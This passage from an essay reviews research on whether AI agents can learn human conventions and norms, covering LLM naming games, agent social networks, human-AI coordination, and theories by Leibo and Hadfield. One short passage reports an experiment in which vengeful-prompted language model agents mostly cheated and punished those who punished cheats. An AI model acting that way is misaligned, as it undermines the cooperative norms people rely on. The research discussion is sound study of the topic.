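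Anagnou and Salge count the winning letter as a norm. Their definition, which deliberately leaves out psychology, is that a norm is a regularity that group members maintain through their reactions to one another, and that could have turned out differently in a similar group. But they object that the experimenters supplied the points and told the agents to want them. The game shows that language models can sustain a norm when someone gives them an incentive to, but not which norms they would form without one. The norm is also thin, because the 50-point loss comes from the rules rather than from anyone's disapproval.

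### Larger groups and agents at large

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the population grows in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Because running a language model for every move is slow, they first extracted from each of four models the probability of choosing either of two words, given every memory an agent could have. With a memory of five interactions, there are 1,365 possible memories. They then ran the game from the stored probabilities, using socially loaded word pairs such as "her" and "his".

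Interaction sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. It could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents tended to prefer "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to prefer "gay".

Early chance can decide which of two words a small group of agents adopts, but in larger groups chance averages out and the same word keeps winning. Flint and colleagues found that beyond some size, every population that reached a consensus reached the same one. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Anagnou and Salge conclude that such a population no longer has a norm in their sense, because a rerun would never produce a different outcome.

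Researchers have also begun to study agents outside the laboratory. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a social network where language model agents post, comment and vote while people watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether taking part changed the agents. The researchers split each agent's posts into batches and found that the next batch was no closer in content to the posts that had earned the most votes than to those that had earned the fewest. The results looked the same when they shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post also did not make an agent's later posts more like it.

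Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached a more favourable conclusion from the activity of 148,000 agents on the same site. They grouped similar posts and had a language model judge whether each group reflected a norm. In 130 of 189 communities, at least one group did. They also studied a flood of automated posts for trading a digital token. In communities unrelated to such trading, agents wrote 886 different posts about the flood. Of these, 305 were complaints, including that no actual conversations were left.

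I would put less weight on the recurring posts than on the complaints, because posts in a community can resemble each other when agents run on similar models or use the same template, even if no one's reaction keeps the pattern in place. The complaints look like attempts at enforcement, but a further test would be needed to show that they changed what the offenders did. Feng and colleagues also report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most successful post, and that their later posts had less to do with their declared interests. Approval may therefore change what agents write as well as how much. Li and colleagues found no movement towards the posts that had earned votes, but both results can be true, since an agent can drift away from its declared interests without moving towards what others liked. It is still unclear how far agents adapt to each other when no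 game rewards them for matching.

### Converging on human conventions

Suppose a care home has ten conventions, each with two workable options, such as whether the snack queue forms on the left or the right. A population of robots develops its own ten from scratch, settling each one independently and with no bias towards either option. The robots will match the home on any one convention with probability 1/2, and on all ten with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The probability of matching on at least eight is 56 in 1,024, or about 5.5%. The robots would coordinate perfectly among themselves in every case, so we can infer almost nothing from that about how they would get on with the residents.

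Robots that run on language models start with some knowledge of human customs from their training text. If that raises the probability of a match on each convention to p, and the ten remain independent, the probability of matching them all is p^10, which is 35% when p is 0.9 and 90% when p is 0.99. Training on human text can therefore make an unlikely full match likely, but only for customs that people write about. If seven of the ten are common customs, with p at 0.99, and three are local ones that the text doesn't help with, like the armchair, the probability falls to 0.99^7 × (1/2)^3, or about 12%.

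The bias can also favor the wrong convention. In Britain, a population that had read mostly about right-hand traffic might choose the correct side less often than a coin toss would. We also cannot infer p from a single agent's preference, because interaction can reverse that preference. Flint and colleagues tested four models with nearly identical individual leanings between "her" and "his", yet populations of two of the models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his". In a large enough population, the outcome for each convention is almost certain, so the chance of matching the home on all ten is close to either one or zero. It is close to zero if the population has a firm bias against even one of the home's conventions.

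Artificial agents may even develop the reverse of a norm that people would want. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language model agents could cheat, punish cheats, and punish those who failed to punish. When the prompt made the agents very bold and vengeful, two of ten runs ended with nearly all the agents cheating and some punishing those who punished cheats.

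A defender of the emergence view can reply that the robots need not settle conventions alone. A new agent that switches after a failure would usually adopt the letter its population has already agreed on within a move or two. Agents in this tradition therefore seem able to join a convention as well as found one. But the naming game makes joining very easy, because the prompt lists the options and shows after every move whether it succeeded. In a care home, nobody gives a robot a list of options or tells it after every move whether it succeeded.

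### Agents trained with copies of themselves

This problem appeared in practice in reinforcement learning before language models became common partners. Agents trained by playing copies of themselves had done very well against human experts at Go and several video games, without ever having played a human before. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, suspected that this worked because the games were competitive. An opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the agent, but when two players share a score, an unexpected move by either one can hurt both.

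Researchers tested how well artificial agents cooperate with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but much worse with a program that imitated human play. The researchers trained another agent with a partner that imitated recorded human games, about 16 for each kitchen. Then 60 people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human-like partner did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the other agents in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people worked out their partner's habits and adjusted to them.

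Those habits were conventions of a kind. One kitchen had two pots, but the agents trained with copies of themselves had learned to use only the top one. They waited for soup from it while the human filled the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would go round in a particular direction, and kept bumping into the human until the human gave way.

Human data may not be the only remedy for this. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss, and later work suggests the same. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it scored higher with people than an expert human partner did. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports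 that varying both the partners and the kitchens also beat earlier methods in games with 73 people. An agent trained on many conventions seems less likely to act as if its partner shares its own.

### Agents that learn from an expert

In the studies described so far, the agents either created a convention or started with one. Two other projects used multi-agent training to produce learning closer to how a child picks up a practice from someone who already has it.

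Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed novices in a small grid world with three goal tiles. An agent earned a point for each tile it visited in the right order and lost 1.5 points for a wrong one, but nothing showed which order was right. Experts at the task moved around in the same world. They had no reason to teach, and the novices earned nothing for copying them.

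Ordinary reinforcement learning agents learned nothing from the experts. Each took the free point for its first tile and then stopped. The learning rule helps explain this. It updates an agent's policy by a sum of terms of the form ∇log π(a|s) × R, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and R is the reward that follows. If an agent watches an expert do something useful but earns no reward itself, R is zero and so is the update.

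The researchers therefore gave the novices a second task: predicting what they would see next. Doing this well requires predicting where the expert will go, so a novice learns from watching even when it earns no reward. Most novices trained this way eventually scored higher than the experts, although some runs failed completely. The successful novices waited while an expert found the right order and incurred the penalties for mistakes, and then followed the expert. They could also follow new experts through mazes they had never seen.

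Learning from experts required more than the prediction task. The environment had to contain experts, and mistakes had to be penalised, because novices that could explore without penalty did not learn to rely on others. The experts also changed colour as they scored, which showed who was worth following. Novices that always had an expert nearby became helpless without one, so Ndousse and colleagues fixed this by having them train alone much of the time.

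The Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, extended the idea to a three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles. The agent again had to visit goals in a hidden order. It had trained only with scripted experts, yet it could follow a human player through a course it had never seen and repeat the route after the human had left. Its weights were fixed by then, so it was learning within the episode. Reversing a correct order gave the same reward, but the agent consistently took the direction its demonstrator had shown, which suggests that it was using the demonstration and not just its own exploration.

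The team's list of ingredients overlaps with that of Ndousse and colleagues. The agent needed a memory, an expert, periods in which the expert disappeared, tasks that varied widely, and a bias towards attending to the expert, which came from having to predict where the expert was. The team also proves, for a simple case, that the agent must be unable to see some of what determines its reward. Otherwise, the expert's behaviour gives it no new information, and reinforcement learning gives it no reason to pay attention.

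These results make it harder to use emergence as a case against the argument from child development. The agents developed an ability to learn from others by training with other agents, without anyone programming imitation into them. The team presents its work as support for Heyes's idea that such abilities are cognitive gadgets. The work shows that general learning can produce one in a machine, though not that infants acquire theirs in the same way. However, the designers had to supply knowledgeable companions and a tendency to watch them, similar to the interest in faces and voices that Heyes thinks infants are born with.

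The agents also learned to follow others only because doing so earned them points. The experts and novices had the same goals, so a novice could score by taking the route an expert demonstrated. A robot earns no points for leaving the armchair empty, so neither kind of training gives it a reason to copy people who leave it empty.

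## The view that predicting human behaviour is enough

In those two projects, agents learned from experts because it earned them points. People don't seem to follow most customs for that kind of reason. A visitor walks past the empty armchair because visitors don't sit there, without weighing comfort against the risk of a frown. Leibo and colleagues (December 2024) and Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, built a general theory of human decisions on this idea. They propose to treat each person as having something like a language model in the brain, trained on the surrounding culture, and to treat action as that model's continuation of the story so far. If they are right, a system that has learned to predict human behaviour already has most of what people use to act appropriately.

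### How a prediction becomes an action

The model of a person has three parts. The pattern-completion network, written p, predicts how a text continues, as a language model does. The memory stores past experiences as text. The workspace holds whatever is relevant to the current decision, and the person, or "actor", builds a new one for each observation.

In the standard example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. This observation enters the workspace, and the memory then supplies related items, such as that Alice is hungry and likes apples. The network receives all this along with the question of what Alice does next. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple, and the actor playing Alice adopts that prediction as her decision. The episode then goes into memory.

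The workspace at time t is z_t = (o_t, z_t¹, …, z_tᴷ, a_t), where o_t is the observation, z_t¹, …, z_tᴷ are memories or intermediate thoughts, and a_t is the action. The network draws the action from p(a_t | o_t, z_t¹, …, z_tᴷ), so a stored memory affects the action only if it reaches the workspace. If Alice recalls that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden would have the same effect, but she would recall it in many more situations. If the table held a plate instead of a banana, Alice would not need a memory to avoid eating it, because the network's weights already contain the knowledge that plates are not food.

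An actor can also ask itself questions before it acts. Each answer enters the workspace and influences the next answer. Leibo and colleagues borrow three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. The actor asks what kind of situation it is in, then what kind of person it is, and finally what "a person such as I" does in that kind of situation. The visitor might answer that this is a care-home lounge in the morning, that she is a resident's niece, and that visitors fetch a folding chair.

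An actor that maximises expected value considers what could follow from each of its options and picks the action a with the highest value of Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome), where U measures how good an outcome is. The modeller has to choose U, and small changes to it can alter the result. Leibo and colleagues want to do without U. They accept that people respond to incentives and sometimes calculate, but they regard calculation as another learned practice, which economists and managers follow because their colleagues expect it. Hadza bow makers, by contrast, produce very effective bows without understanding some of the trade-offs in the design, and many explain their choices with remarks like "it is the Hadza way".

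Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory explains everything that theories of reward explain, with fewer assumptions. They reason that a sufficiently powerful network, if told to maximise some quantity, will produce the action that does so. But a network that powerful could produce almost any behaviour, depending on its training. The theory therefore predicts little until someone specifies what the network has learned, which takes far more numbers than specifying a typical utility function. This weakens their claim to make fewer assumptions, but it doesn't show that a machine built this way would behave badly.

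### Conventions and norms without rewards

Leibo and colleagues turned Millikan's idea about the weight of precedent into a test. The experimenter takes an actor that greets people with "hello" and replaces every such greeting in its memory, whoever said it, with "duck duck duck". The actor is sensitive to convention if this makes it less likely to say "hello" than before, and less likely to say "hello" than "duck duck duck". If m is the original memory, m′ the edited one, a the old action and a′ the new one, the conditions are p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m) and p(a | o, m′) < p(a′ | o, m′). In a fuller version, the experimenter edits only some of the relevant memories, and the new greeting must become more likely as that share grows.

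Nobody can edit a person's memories this way, but it is feasible with a language model that stores its memories as text. If a robot queues on the left because the residents do, it should switch sides when its memories are changed to show them queuing on the right. It should still brake for walls, even if its memories show other robots failing to brake.

The test can miss conventions, though. In the theory, information that an actor retrieves often enough moves from memory into the network's weights, and deleting the memory then makes no difference. An actor with a deeply ingrained greeting could fail the test and still be following a convention.

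Norms need sanctions as well. Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative when a "generically conventional pattern of sanctioning" encourages it or discourages the alternative. People must respond to the behaviour with approval or disapproval, they must do so because others do, and the practice must extend across a society of strangers. Disapproval of littering in parks meets all these conditions. One of the researchers grew up in a family that expected everyone to wash their hands when they came home, but that convention held only within the family. The armchair rule falls in between, since the staff and residents know one another but visitors may not know them.

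In this theory, a sanction is information that can influence people other than its target. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister won't hear it, but your friend learns something about what people expect of prime ministers. A robot that overhears a resident complain about yesterday's visitor sitting in the armchair could store the remark and become less likely to park there. The reward R_task − λω would not include that remark, because the robot's action did not provoke it.

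### Norms in context and norms in weights

Leibo and colleagues divide norms into explicit and implicit ones. People can state an explicit norm, such as a law, a proverb or the rules of a card game, in words that the whole community shares. It guides actors when they bring it into the workspace. People apply an implicit norm, such as how close to stand in conversation or how much to tip, fairly consistently but cannot state it precisely. Implicit norms are stored in the network's weights, so actors can follow them without recalling anything. With enough repetition, an explicit norm can become implicit. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the brain's gradual transfer of memories from the hippocampus to the cortex, and to further training of a language model.

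Explicit and implicit norms can conflict, as on a road where the speed limit is 65 miles an hour and everyone drives at 75. Leibo and colleagues think the implicit norm usually prevails, and cite evidence that changing a language model's weights alters its behaviour more reliably than instructing it in a prompt. Argument also has little effect on implicit norms. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about someone who cleans a toilet with the national flag in private. Those who thought it wrong still thought so after giving up every reason they had offered.

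A care robot whose weights are fixed must therefore keep all the home's local rules in its context or its notes, where they influence its behaviour less than training does. If its training has taught it that anyone may use an empty chair, the note about the armchair has to overcome that habit every morning. Notes also can't cover rules that nobody can state, such as how close to a dozing resident one may vacuum. The robot might still pick up such rules from examples, since a few examples in a prompt can steer a language model without changing its weights.

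### Acting appropriately without reading minds

A person who chooses an action by recursive mindreading simulates how others would react, given what they think, including what they think about the person's own thoughts. Leibo and colleagues doubt that people do this very often. A norm applies to everyone in the community, so an actor can represent the norm as a way of classifying behaviour in a situation, without representing any individual. A robot could store the rule that nobody uses the armchair before noon, and check its own plans and other people's conduct against it, without knowing what the absent resident wants.

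Leibo and colleagues also argue that appropriate behaviour is usually easy, using two stories from the philosopher Peter Railton. In one, Martha and her junior colleague Rick cross a busy campus, deep in conversation. Without much thought, they weave through crowds of students, take turns to speak, and never mention that Rick is up for promotion. Dealing with friends and family does require a representation of the particular person, but Leibo and colleagues think it can be simple, such as a record of the person's mood and the state of the relationship.

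They grant exceptions for situations that are highly unfamiliar, complex and important enough to justify the effort. In Railton's other story, Martha is stranded overnight in Dallas and rings her college friend Kim without hesitation. If she were stranded in Tokyo, she would be much slower to ring Kisho, a former exchange student. She wouldn't know whether he would welcome the call, feel obliged to entertain her, or take offence if he later learned that she had been in town and hadn't rung him.

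The 2026 version keeps only a brief remark that such situations are uncommon. That is plausible for adults in their own culture, but newcomers face unfamiliar situations most of the time. A robot in its first week at the care home is more like Martha in Tokyo than Martha on campus. The exception therefore covers much of the process of entering a culture, even if the general claim is right about life afterwards.

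Some norms also refer to what people have in mind. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, Fadda, Parisi and colleagues (2016) gave 60 children a classic task devised by Jean Piaget. Each child had to say who was naughtier, a character who meant well but caused harm or one who meant harm but caused none. Although a community can state the rule that intentions matter without mentioning any individual, anyone applying it has to work out what a particular individual intended.

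### Evidence from young children

Leibo and colleagues rely partly on experiments in *Social Cognition is not Reducible to Theory of Mind* (Clément et al., 2011). The experiments used the false-belief task, in which a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and the object then moves to a new place. When an experimenter asks where the character will look, most three-year-olds name the new place, although the character can't know about it. Three-year-olds did significantly better on versions of the story that included a rule. If toys must go in the basket, for instance, a child can predict that the character will look there without considering what the character believes. In a second experiment, three-year-olds worked out a rule for themselves from a social situation and used it to predict what someone would do.

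Children this young also seem to represent norms in the general way the argument requires. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) conclude that young children understand conventional norms as arbitrary, shared and binding on everyone taking part. In *Wired for Society*, Kaufmann and Clément (2014) use the term "naïve sociology" for such early expectations about what people must do. *Human and nonhuman norms* allows that a learner may sometimes infer a rule from what others believe it to be, but finds this implausible for young children, whose grasp of belief is fragile or absent.

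Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, found signs of such expectations even at 11 months. Infants' pupils widened in surprise when a group disapproved of someone who had behaved like the others, or approved of someone who had behaved differently. This fits a prediction-based theory fairly well, because failed predictions produce surprise. It is weaker evidence that infants think anyone ought to conform, since they may only have learned which response to expect.

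All of these children had social cognition, since three-year-olds who fail the false-belief task have long been following gazes, sharing attention and reading intentions. The experiments show that children can use rules without attributing false beliefs, but attributing false beliefs is only a small part of what Tomasello thinks children need. If Heyes is right that children later come to consider what others expect, mature norm-following also involves some thought about other minds.

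The philosopher Shaun Nichols, whom Leibo and colleagues also cite, takes a middle position. In *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, he argues that altruism and moral judgement both require a minimal ability to read minds, but not perspective taking. One of his examples is a 15-month-old who brought his teddy bear and security blanket to a crying friend. The boy may only have wanted to stop a noise he found unpleasant. Nichols thinks experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson rule out that kind of explanation for adults. Batson's participants watched someone apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take over some of them. Participants who had been led to feel more empathy were as likely to help when they could easily leave as when they had to stay and watch. People who only wanted to relieve their own discomfort would have left when they could. Nichols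 concludes that altruism requires a feeling of concern and the ability to recognise that someone else is in distress. His work therefore supports the claim that recursive mindreading is unnecessary, but not the stronger claim that an agent needs no mindreading at all.

### Feelings, and evidence from autism

Psychologists distinguish moral norms, such as the one against hitting people, from conventional ones, such as the one against wearing pyjamas to school. By the age of three, children judge moral violations as more serious and less dependent on what an authority allows. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* reports that they also enforce moral rules on everyone but conventional rules only on their own group. This is a problem for the claim by Leibo and colleagues (2024) that people feel violations of the arbitrary parts of their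 morality just as strongly as violations of the parts that other cultures may share. They could reply that children learn the difference from adults, who react differently to the two kinds of violation.

Nichols (2002), in *Norms with feeling*, explains the distinction between moral and conventional violations by combining knowledge of what is prohibited with an emotional response to the act. He tested this with disgusting behaviour, such as spitting at the table, and found that people distinguish it from conventional violations in much the same way as they distinguish moral violations. His later book *Sentimental Rules* adds evidence from psychopaths, who lack the usual response to other people's suffering and also fail to treat harmful acts as distinctively moral. If Nichols is right, people's responses to norms depend on more than knowing what is prohibited. Leibo and colleagues suggest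 that an actor's emotional state could be another item in the workspace. A sentence recording distress may be enough to predict what a distressed person would say, but it is less clear that it would have all the effects of the emotion.

Researchers study autistic people to learn how much norms depend on theory of mind, because many autistic people find it hard to attribute mental states. If norms depended heavily on theory of mind, autistic people would probably have trouble judging them. Yet several studies covered in *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* found that they distinguish moral from conventional violations as other people do. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* also reports similar judgements in autistic and other children.

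Autistic children differ more from other children in the reasons they give, more often justifying a verdict by repeating the story or giving a brief, concrete reason. In one study, autistic participants did not rate moral violations as more serious than disgusting ones, such as drinking tomato soup from the bowl at a dinner party. In another, autistic schoolchildren judged wrong actions more harshly if the victim cried, but other children did not. Autistic children may be reaching the usual verdict from more visible cues. If so, their judgement would differ from other children's when a victim hid her distress. A system that learned norms only from outward behaviour could have the same weakness.

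This evidence can't show that norms are learnable with no theory of mind at all, because autistic people who have difficulty with theory of mind don't necessarily lack it. Many pass false-belief tests, and some may work out deliberately what other people understand immediately.

### An agent that already has a culture

Leibo and colleagues begin with an actor who has already absorbed a culture, and admit that they have "less to say" about how culture began or how people develop before they acquire it. They assume that most of a person's network takes shape in early childhood, but don't explain how. They therefore have no reply to Tomasello about children, but they don't need one, because adults might act by completing patterns that they could only have learned through joint attention.

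This gap matters much less for a language model, because the people who wrote its training text had those abilities. The model can benefit from what they learned, just as a reader can use an explorer's map without having explored anything.

The developmental argument regains some force where there is no text to learn from. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt the norms of the population they enter. In the 2024 version, they add that this assumes the newcomer can tell which actions are sanctions and has a network close enough to everyone else's. An adult can fail to meet the first condition. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings against displaying emotion in public, and her hosts had to express their disapproval more and more strongly. Briggs presumably had every ability on Tomasello's list, but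 she did not know how these particular people showed disapproval. Her case suggests that socio-cognitive abilities are not sufficient either.

### Whether prediction includes social cognition

The term "pattern completion" does not specify what an agent must represent to complete patterns well. To reliably continue a story in which a nurse hides a birthday cake from a resident, for example, a network must keep track of what the resident knows or do something equivalent. Leibo and colleagues allow for this. They imagine an actor asking itself, among other questions, how Alice feels about Bob, and they suggest that a network could learn by predicting what other people know.

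They therefore claim both that all decisions are completions of patterns and that most appropriate behaviour involves no sophisticated reasoning about minds. The first claim could be true and the second false, if completing the patterns required a great deal of such reasoning. Evidence that a language model predicts human behaviour well doesn't show whether it does.

Cases where following a rule might not serve its purpose are more informative. If the resident who uses the armchair goes into hospital for a week, a robot that has learned only the rule will keep the chair empty. A robot that also considers what people want might offer it to somebody else, or might realise that her friends would hate to see anyone in it. Either robot could work by pattern completion.

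It is also unclear how a robot should answer one of the three questions, the one about what kind of person it is. Roles matter a great deal in the theory, and conduct that suits a judge may not suit a litigant. Leibo and colleagues suggest telling a cleaning robot to behave as a human janitor would, which probably works when it finds candy wrappers or lost phones. But a human carer may hold a resident's hand, or gossip in the kitchen about who was rude at lunch, and residents may want neither from a machine. Text about human carers helps predict what human carers do, but people are still deciding what they will accept from robots in that role, so a robot would have to learn this partly from how people respond to it.

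## The view that agents must learn from social sanctions

A resident who dislikes having a robot hold her hand will probably pull it away or complain. Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI systems need to learn from such responses above all. With Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, she argues that agents need normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, identify the behaviour that caused them, and adjust that behaviour. They think a robot could know everything ever written about carers and still lack this ability.

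An early version of the idea appeared in Hadfield's 2018 article for TechCrunch, which Slashdot excerpted at length under the title *Safe AI Requires Cultural Intelligence*. She wrote that a machine that can perform any cognitive task has to learn both the biology of tomatoes and the norms for what people do with them. Unlike the biology, the norms differ from group to group, and people remake them daily as they decide whether to tell someone that this isn't how we do things here. By 2026, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell had developed this idea into a technical research agenda for AI agents that run businesses or advise city councils.

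### Why fixed values may not suffice

Hadfield criticises the usual view of alignment, in which developers find out what individuals prefer and train a model to satisfy those preferences. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of her talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that human societies instead bring people's behaviour into line with a shared classification of what is acceptable, while leaving their preferences as different as before. For example, a smoker who steps outside a restaurant to smoke still wants to smoke at the table.

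The classification may be too large for developers to supply in advance. Wynn and colleagues, including Hadfield, point out that norms cover almost everything people do, because they include permissions, such as being allowed to choose one's own books, as well as prohibitions. Norms also change, sometimes within a single interaction. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* considers a robot trained on children's stories as examples of good conduct. Stories from ten or twenty years ago may teach it ways of raising children that parents have since abandoned.

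Hadfield and her co-authors think that no set of instructions would be complete even if norms never changed. Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and reputation. A local official then urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The instructions don't cover this. A human buyer would fall back on the law and on what colleagues and customers would think, but those have gaps too, which courts and communities fill as cases come up. So in some cases, nobody could have given the agent the right answer in advance, because courts and communities had not yet decided it.

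A developer could respond by giving a model good judgement instead of a list of rules. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to act, discusses this choice, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that a constitution favouring judgement should in principle cope better with changing circumstances. A robot with good judgement would still need to learn which armchair to leave empty, but it could have a fixed commitment to finding out and respecting local customs. Hadfield and her co-authors want something close to this, so their argument is a stronger objection to fixing the content of norms in advance than to fixing values.

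### Punishment first, compliance second

The theory behind normative competence comes from a model that Hadfield published with Barry Weingast in 2012. Hadfield and Weingast ask why ordinary people punish violations that did them no harm, and how they come to punish the same ones, whereas most theories of norms focus on why people comply. Once people in a group reliably punish such violations and agree on which ones to punish, even selfish people comply to avoid punishment.

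Punishment here includes mockery, criticism and refusing to do business with someone. A group needs what Hadfield and Weingast call a classification institution to coordinate punishment. It sorts behaviour into punishable and not punishable for everyone in the group. The institution can be a court or a council of elders, or it can be entirely implicit. If it is implicit, an outsider can discover the classification only by watching what people do and how others respond, or by asking them.

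The classification has to be shared, as an example with invented numbers shows. A tired visitor gets a benefit of 3 from sitting in the armchair, and each disapproving look reduces that by 1. If all five people in the lounge disapprove, sitting down leaves her with 3 − 5 = −2, so she fetches a folding chair. If only two of them care about the chair, and the other three disapprove only of people who talk during the news, she is left with 3 − 2 = 1 and sits down. All five are as ready to disapprove as before, but too few of them object to the same thing to deter her.

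Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) state in *Normative Modules* that sanctions resolve a conflict between individual and group interest when violators lose more from the sanction than they gain from the violation. If the same people meet indefinitely, very many punishment schemes can be stable, and the institution's role is to select one.

Why people punish others when doing so leaves them worse off is still an open question. They may have an innate taste for it. Groups may also punish those who fail to punish, or people may punish to signal that they still support the rules. Only the first explanation depends on human psychology. The model's only assumption about its agents is that they pursue their own interests, which is why Hadfield and her co-authors think it can apply to machines. They don't claim that it accurately describes how people decide.

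In a small band of foragers, people may be able to settle what is punishable just by talking. Larger and more varied societies have more disputes, and Hadfield argues that these create a demand for an identifiable authority. Because that authority relies on ordinary people to act on its rulings, it has to be clear, general, neutral and reasonably stable. It also lets the group change its rules without losing order. For example, when a legislature forbids driving without a seat belt, which was once acceptable, people adjust within a few years.

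### What silly rules might be for

If punishing others burdens the punisher, it seems odd that groups spend so much effort on silly rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine hunting trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun. An AI system that inferred the purpose of these practices from how well the arrows work might skip the smoking and use feathers of any colour. It would then resemble the one man in the village who makes very long arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with them.

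Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules let people check, with little at stake, whether their neighbours still enforce rules. In their simulation, each encounter involves a potential rule-breaker, a victim and a bystander. Some bystanders always punish and others never do, and the rule-breaker complies only in front of a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If θ is the share of punishers, the victim's expected payoff is θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1, so members benefit from staying in the group only if θ is above one half. Members don't know θ, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet. A member who leaves never returns. Under a silly rule, the victim has nothing at stake, but everyone still learns whether the bystander was a punisher. If nine in ten encounters involve silly rules, a member observes ten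 bystanders for every encounter that involves an important rule.

The researchers then made members less confident in their estimate of the share of punishers. The estimate stayed at 60%, which was the true share, but members now treated it as based on two past observations instead of fifty. One non-punisher would now lower a member's estimate to 40%, compared with 59% for a confident member. With few silly rules, the groups that survived this change lost most of their members first. When 90% of encounters involved silly rules and punishers lost little by signalling their type, about 75% of groups lasted 250 time steps, with an average of 50 of their original 100 members. When the researchers also cut the true share of punishers to 40%, membership was no longer worthwhile, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster, as they should. In groups whose members were already confident, however,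 silly rules brought no benefit and drove people away once signalling became burdensome.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a different benefit. Eight reinforcement learning agents gathered berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent ate it, every further berry was worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay made it very hard for an agent to learn which berry had caused the drop. In some runs the poisonous berry was taboo, and any agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour. Agents could also zap each other. The target lost 35 points and the attacker normally lost 20, but an attacker who zapped a marked agent earned 15.

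Groups did better with the taboo than without it, even after counting the reward lost to punishment, and better still when a harmless berry was taboo as well. Köster and colleagues' explanation is that punishing a marked agent takes the same skill whatever the rule, so a silly rule gives extra practice at it, whereas an agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. The agents first learn to enforce the rules well, and then learn from being punished what not to eat. They had no built-in concept of a rule or a violation, so the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that every learner must think about other minds to enforce and follow a norm. But the experimenters made enforcement easier by marking violators and rewarding agents for punishing them. The simulations suggest how silly rules can help a group that already punishes, but they don't explain why real groups have such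 rules.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn AI designers against treating all enforced rules alike. Silly rules can vary from place to place for no reason, while important ones tend to vary only when something causes the difference. When following every rule becomes too burdensome, agents should drop the silly ones first. In a fire, for example, a care robot may push the armchair aside but should not leave a resident behind.

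They also ask what happens if many machines join a group and never enforce its silly rules, since people would then have fewer chances to see whether anyone still punishes violations. The 2026 agenda proposes that AI agents should help to punish, for instance by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. Otherwise, people would have less reason to behave as they deal more with machines. An agent would have to learn how to punish as well as what to punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that societies differ substantially in their metanorms, the informal rules about how to enforce norms.

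### Inferring a rule from a sanction

A small calculation shows how a newcomer could learn from sanctions. A lounge has two doors, one of them red. The newcomer considers three hypotheses equally likely at first: that nobody may use the red door, that nobody may enter while someone is leaving, and that there is no rule. The newcomer assumes that people sanction a violation with probability 0.9 and any other act, by mistake or out of bad temper, with probability 0.05. First, someone enters through the red door while another person is leaving, and is sanctioned. Later, someone enters through the red door when nobody is leaving, and is not sanctioned.

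To apply Bayes' rule, the newcomer multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what happened if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Hypothesis | At the start | Chance of the first sanction | After the first entry | Chance of no sanction the second time | After the second entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No red door | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
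| No entering while someone leaves | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| No rule | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The first event makes it very unlikely that there is no rule, but it can't separate the two candidates because the person broke both. The second event separates them. The product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the red door and 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 for entering while someone leaves. After observing other people twice, the newcomer has gone from ignorance to 86% confidence without breaking a rule itself.

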